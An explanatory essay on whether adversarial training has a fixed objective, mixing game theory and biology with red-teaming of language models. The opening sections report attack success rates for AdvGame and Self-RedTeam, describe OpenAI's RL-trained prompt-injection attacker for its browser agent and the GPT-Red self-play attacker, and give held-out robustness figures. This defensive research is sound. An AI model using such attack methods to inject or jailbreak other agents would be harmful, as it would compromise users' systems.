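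Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam and found that attacks succeeded less often against AdvGame, at 8.5% against 41.1% on WildJailbreak and 4.7% against 16.8% on HarmBench. They also tested a version of AdvGame that is closer to Self-RedTeam. Its judge scores each reply by itself, but it keeps separate weights and rewards that are not zero-sum. Attacks on this version succeeded 22.3% of the time on WildJailbreak and 14.9% on HarmBench. Separate weights and different rewards may therefore explain over half of the gap on WildJailbreak, but very little of it on HarmBench.

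### What AI companies have published

Developers commonly reward models for resisting attacks collected from human testers, other language models and real use, according to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which cites a 2025 Anthropic report among other sources. Wallace and colleagues argue that these collections are too small and that models quickly overfit to them.

According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections that work on its browser agent. The attacker can test an attack in a simulator, see how the agent would respond, and revise the attack before submitting it. OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed.

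GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is a larger attacker of this kind. OpenAI trained it by self-play against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time, with about as much compute as it uses on reinforcement learning for a production model. The rewards are typically asymmetric, because the defender must also finish its original task. GPT-Red can query the defender repeatedly while composing an attack, so it combines what it learned in training with a new search against the current model, much like the image attackers that receive the learner's gradient.

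In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later attackers were almost always better against every saved version of the defender, and the defender's robustness on separate tests rose fairly steadily. This suggests that the two sides were not just cycling through old strategies, as in the game θδ. Defenders trained against a learning attacker also became more robust than those trained against a frozen one.

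GPT-Red trained against many defenders because, with just one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) likewise reports that training an attacker and a defender together tends to make attacks less diverse. Self-play therefore does not automatically produce the diversity that Liu and colleagues found.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated, alongside its ordinary tasks. GPT-Red's training partners were earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. If the set of attacks stayed the same throughout training, GPT-5.6's loss on them was a fixed function of its weights. This function was an average over selected attacks rather than a worst case.

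### Testing with fresh attacks

A model's success against the attacker it trained with can overstate its robustness to other attacks. AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 11.3% of harmful requests against the Qwen defender, while GCG attacks computed afresh against the same defender succeeded on 25.3%. Paulus and colleagues restricted AdvGame's attacker to readable text, and GCG has no such restriction, so part of the gap comes from GCG's larger perturbation set.

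GPT-5.6's measured robustness depends heavily on which attacks are counted. When GPT-Red composed new attacks in scenarios outside its training, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. But Wallace and colleagues had also set aside GPT-Red's strongest earlier attacks and some entire task categories for testing, and on these GPT-5.6's robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though errors in the automatic grading account for some of the failures. The strongest attacks are a better guide to the worst case, but they may still understate it because the attacker that produced them had not trained against GPT-5.6.

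Real attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to concentrate in a few vulnerable scenarios and these tests left out the other safeguards around a deployed model. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

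## Does the kind of adversary decide whether the objective is fixed?

The language-model methods do not divide neatly into best-response adversaries with a fixed training objective and learned adversaries without one. GPT-5.6 may have had a fixed loss on attacks that a learned adversary wrote, while R2D2 has no attacker network but has a loss that depends on its stored prompts. Still, there is a good argument for the division.

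### The case for yes

An exact best response is a rule that maps θ to δ. Substituting this rule into the payoff gives φ(θ), a function of θ alone. When the best response is unique, the learner's ordinary update follows the gradient of φ, by Danskin's theorem. Mądry and colleagues conclude from this theory and their experiments that they can solve the min-max problem reliably.

EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* treats the training objective as a function from a network's parameters θ to a number, with all the training data built in. This works for a dataset chosen in advance, and also for an adversary without memory, because we can build in the adversary's rule instead of the data. A learned adversary adds a second input, its own parameters ψ. The loss at step t is then L(θ, ψₜ), where ψₜ results from all the adversary's earlier updates.

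Deep learning relies on the guarantee that gradient descent on one objective converges to a local minimum. In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) point out that this guarantee fails when several losses interact. They list GANs among the models that do not optimize a single objective, and say that progress cannot be measured without one.

The argument works for an exact best response recomputed at every step and for a partly trained adversary. But those two cases differ because of what the adversary retains from earlier steps, and other adversaries combine memory and training differently.

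### The reset test

To test for memory, we can stop training at some θ and average the learner's gradient over many batches. We then replace whatever the adversary has stored, keep θ fixed, and average again. If any replacement changes the expected gradient, the learner's loss depends on history; otherwise, the update depends on θ alone.

The circling game θδ fails this test. In the simultaneous run described earlier, θ was close to zero after 16 updates, when δ was 0.54, and again after 47, when δ was −0.63. Swapping those two values of δ would reverse the learner's next step, but it would not change an exact best response.

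An untrained adversary is a poor replacement, because almost any learned adversary would then fail, including one that could recover in a few steps. It is better to use the adversary from an earlier point in the run, or from another run with a different random seed. We can then keep θ frozen, let the adversary train, and see how long the difference lasts. With an adversary learning rate of 0.1, the results for three of the earlier payoffs are very different:

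- On θδ − δ²/2, the difference falls to 1% of its initial size in 44 steps.
- On θδ with θ frozen at 0.01, an adversary moved from δ = 1 to δ = −1 takes 2,000 steps to return.
- On 0.2θδ − cos δ with θ near zero, an adversary moved to the other peak never returns.

Zheng and colleagues nearly ran this test when they attacked a network with perturbations made for its earlier versions. The losses and error rates hardly changed, so their stored perturbations probably stayed effective as the network changed. But they did not compare gradients, and two perturbations with the same loss can move θ in different directions.

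A schedule can also make the loss depend on history. Wang and colleagues' attack becomes more thorough as training goes on, so the program has to keep track of the current epoch. A full test should reset the epoch counter too.

The table applies the test, along with the earlier questions about fixedness, to eight kinds of adversary.

| Adversary | Does a reset change the expected update? | Is the loss a function of θ alone? | Is the update its gradient? | Do small updates lower φ? |
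|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | No | Yes, φ | Yes, if the best response is unique | Yes, away from ties |
| PGD with random starts | No | Yes, the average over starts | Approximately | While the attack's error is small |
| One-step attack | No | Yes | Almost everywhere, but the loss can jump | Until the attack stops working |
| Attacker with another loss, no memory | No | Yes | Usually not | No guarantee |
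| Stale perturbation | Yes | No | No such function | If θ has moved little and the best response changes gradually |
| Slow learned adversary | Yes | No | No such function | Not reliably, and training can circle |
| Fast learned adversary | Yes, but the change may fade quickly | Nearly, if it fades | Nearly | Mostly, if it can find the worst perturbation |
| One model in both roles | No, since there is no separate adversary to reset | Yes | No | No guarantee |

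(PGD's update is only approximately a gradient because its loss jumps at different values of θ for different starting points. Averaging over the starts turns those jumps into a slope, which the update ignores.)

The kind of adversary therefore does not decide whether the objective is fixed. The adversary's memory determines whether the learner has one loss function, and the quality of the attack largely determines whether training lowers φ. A one-step attack has no memory, but after catastrophic overfitting the learner can have a low training loss and no robustness. A fast learned adversary fails a strict reset test but can keep the learner close to descent on φ.

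An exact best response can also fail if the program does not recompute it often enough. Balcan and colleagues fully retrained a linear classifier against each exact attack and proved that its weights may never converge. During a round, the stored attack affects every update. But if we count a whole round as one update, the new weights depend only on the old ones, so the process passes the reset test and may still never converge.

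### The payoff never changes

One objection is that L(θ, δ) stays the same throughout training in every zero-sum game, so the objective was never in doubt. But training as a whole does not lower L, because the adversary is raising it. In continuous time, and away from the limits on δ,

dL/dt = −‖∂L/∂θ‖² + τ‖∂L/∂δ‖²

At an exact best response, the second term is zero, so the payoff falls. With a partly trained adversary, either term can be larger, so the payoff can rise or fall. In the circling game at equal speeds, the payoff changes at the rate θ² − δ², which changes sign four times per lap.

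The objection does establish that if L and the perturbation set are fixed, φ is fixed too, so we can compare the worst-case losses of any two checkpoints, whatever adversary the learner trained against. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for zero-sum games, in saying that there is no way to measure progress. Computing φ is hard, but a strong new attack gives an estimate for an image classifier, and training a new discriminator against a frozen generator gives one for a GAN.

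### Both players follow a fixed rule

If we treat θ and ψ as a single list of parameters, the program updates that list by a fixed rule that depends only on its current values, but the rule need not lower any fixed objective. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) notes that every continuous dynamical system arises as simultaneous gradient descent in some game. We can build such a game by giving each coordinate its own player and choosing that player's loss so that its negative gradient equals the velocity we want. The players can then follow any smooth motion, including endless orbits.

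Balduzzi and colleagues show how to tell when a joint rule is gradient descent. They stack the gradients of all the players' losses into one vector, take its matrix of derivatives, and split that matrix into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, simultaneous descent follows the gradient of a single function. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, the motion keeps the length of the stacked vector constant, which explains the circling on θδ.

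In a zero-sum game, the learner minimizes L and the adversary minimizes −L. The off-diagonal blocks of the matrix are therefore ∂²L/∂θ∂δ and minus its transpose. The matrix can be symmetric only if both blocks are zero, which means L must have the form f(θ) + g(δ). Balduzzi and colleagues give the example x² + y², where the joint update is gradient descent on x² − y² and y has no effect on how x moves. With separate parameters, a zero-sum game can follow a single gradient only if the adversary has no effect on the learner's update.

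*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes the circling to the lack of a single function whose gradient the players follow. That cannot be the whole explanation, because θδ − δ²/2 has the same antisymmetric part and still converges.

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system without using an objective function, as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points to a small set of target states and continues to do so after a disturbance. A program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent qualifies, because it still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites its current estimate. A satellite doesn't qualify, because a push leaves it in a different orbit.

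By this definition, θδ in continuous time behaves like the satellite. The penalized game θδ − δ²/2 is an optimizing system, even though a reset changes the learner's next update, because the definition depends on where the system ends up. The reset test instead checks whether history affects the learner's current update.

However, an optimizing system in this sense need not make the learner more robust. When δ is bounded, simultaneous steps on θδ lead to a loop from almost every starting point, so the loop also qualifies as a target, even though the worst-case loss keeps rising and falling along it.

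### Momentum also carries history

Heavy-ball momentum updates the learner using a decaying sum of past gradients instead of only the latest one. Two runs at the same θ can therefore take different steps, but people don't usually say that momentum changes the loss. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, also find decaying memory in Adam and related methods, which developers commonly use to train large language models. If any stored history ruled out a fixed objective, most of those models would have been trained without a fixed objective.

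Replacing the gradients stored for momentum changes the learner's next update but not its loss at the current θ, whereas replacing a stored adversary can change that loss immediately. The reset test should therefore compare the gradients before the optimizer adds momentum.

How quickly the memory fades also matters. Cattaneo and Shigida show that a method whose memory decays fast enough stays close to one with no memory. For heavy-ball momentum with learning rate h and decay factor β, the memoryless version is gradient descent with learning rate h/(1 − β) on approximately

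L + [hβ / (2(1 − β)²)] · ‖∂L/∂θ‖²

This modified loss is still a function of θ alone. With L = θ²/2, h = 0.001 and β = 0.9, momentum shrinks θ by 1.11% per step after the first few steps. The modified loss predicts 1.09%, while descent on the original loss at the same adjusted learning rate gives 1.00%. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) extends the approximation to any desired precision.

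A similar replacement works when the influence of past θ on the adversary fades quickly. On θδ − δ²/2 with τ = 100, the learner soon effectively descends 1.01 times θ²/2. But on θδ without limits, δ is its starting value plus η times the sum of every past θ. No term in that sum fades, so the replacement fails. The comparison with momentum is therefore a fair objection for adversaries with short memories, but not for adversaries in general.

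Momentum can also make a fixed loss rise for a while. If h is 0.01 in the same example, θ overshoots zero by about 15% of its starting distance, and the loss rises on the far side before it falls again.

### Someone has to choose the perturbation set

φ can be the training objective even though it depends on the perturbation set, because every training loss depends on choices like this, including the choice of data. The loss is fixed as long as those choices stay the same during training.

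The choice does limit what we can conclude from a low φ, because a fixed objective can still be the wrong one for the attacks that matter.

In evolutionary biology, *Causes of maladaptation* distinguishes a "moving target", where the environment changes by itself, from an "arrow-induced target shift", where an evolving population changes which traits do best. A developer who raises ε on a schedule creates a moving target. A recomputed attack shifts only because the learner has moved, and φ already includes that shift. A learned adversary also shifts in response to the learner, but it lags, so its current position depends on more than θ.

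### Three meanings of "objective"

People use "objective" to mean the loss someone writes down, the function whose gradient the updates follow, or the quantity that training actually lowers. These are all the same function in ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps, but they can differ in adversarial training.

In the clearest case, the truncated attack on L = θ₁δ + θ₂δ², the written objective was the worst-case loss, but the updates did not follow the gradient of any function, and training steadily lowered θ₁². In group DRO, each update follows the gradient of a weighted loss whose weights change during training. For convex losses, the learner's parameters, averaged over training, still approach the minimum of the written objective, the worst-group loss.

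GANs also have a written objective, the loss against the best possible discriminator. This is compatible with Balduzzi and colleagues' claim that GANs do not optimize a single objective, because they mean that the updates do not follow the gradient of one function.

Biologists face a similar problem when a trait's value depends on how common it is. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, explains that there is then no fixed function from traits to fitness. In the Hawk-Dove game, animals compete for a resource worth V. A hawk takes it from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight for it, in which case the loser's payoff is −C. If C is greater than V, selection leads to a stable mixture in which the share of hawks is V/C. With V = 2 and C = 4, the average payoff is 1 in a population of doves but 0.5 in the stable mixture, so selection halves the average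 payoff even though it follows a fixed rule.

Okasha argues that at such an equilibrium we can still say what a trait is for, because every animal's behaviour is a best response to the rest of the population. This is harder if the population never settles. By analogy, a learner that reaches an equilibrium may have features we can explain as defences against its adversary, even if its loss kept changing during training.

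In *Frequency dependence 3.0*, Metz and Geritz (2016) call fitness frequency-independent if types can be ranked by which can invade which, with no rock-paper-scissors patterns, and they consider this exceedingly rare in realistic models. In adversarial training, one could look for such a ranking by testing every saved learner against every saved adversary. OpenAI's researchers found that later versions of their attacker almost always did better against every saved defender, which is evidence of steady progress by the attacker. But a ranking of the versions from one run does not prove that training lowers one function of θ.

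### From a fixed objective to a goal

A model trained to minimize a fixed loss need not have low loss as its goal, or have any goal at all. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it is optimized for, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. Image classifiers are trained to make few errors, so that is their purpose, but they generally do not search for anything either.

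Even if the model has a goal, the loss may not determine which one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward throughout training, and would behave differently only when they met a blue door. An adversary that could repaint the doors would expose the difference during training, whether or not it had a memory, so the perturbation set matters more here than whether the objective is fixed.

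A model trained on a changing loss may still have goals. Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training, a model's outputs depend on its internal workings and no longer on the training objective. They compare training to evolution, which produced humans, who pursue goals of their own. If Okasha is right that selection often has no fixed function from traits to fitness, goals can emerge without a fixed objective.

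Researchers have to study a model to find out whether it has a goal, and none of the following approaches depends on whether the training loss was fixed. *Outer vs inner misalignment* defines a model's goals as internal representations of outcomes that correlate strongly with how the model values those outcomes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to define a formal measure of goal-directedness relative to a known utility function or a set of candidates. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure can be objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

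Whether the training process itself has a goal is a separate question. Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, which Wilson reviews under the same title, makes a similar distinction about evolution. Okasha thinks biologists are often justified in describing organisms as agents with goals, but often go too far when they describe natural selection that way. Okasha also finds no general theoretical justification for the claim that selection maximizes fitness.

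The case for a fixed objective is stronger when training against an exact best response, because a programmer wrote down the loss and, where the best response is unique, Danskin's theorem shows that small steps lower it. But calling this loss the "goal" of training adds little. Updates that lower θ² also lower |θ| and θ⁴, so the updates alone don't determine which function is the goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick has the trivial objective of doing exactly what it does.
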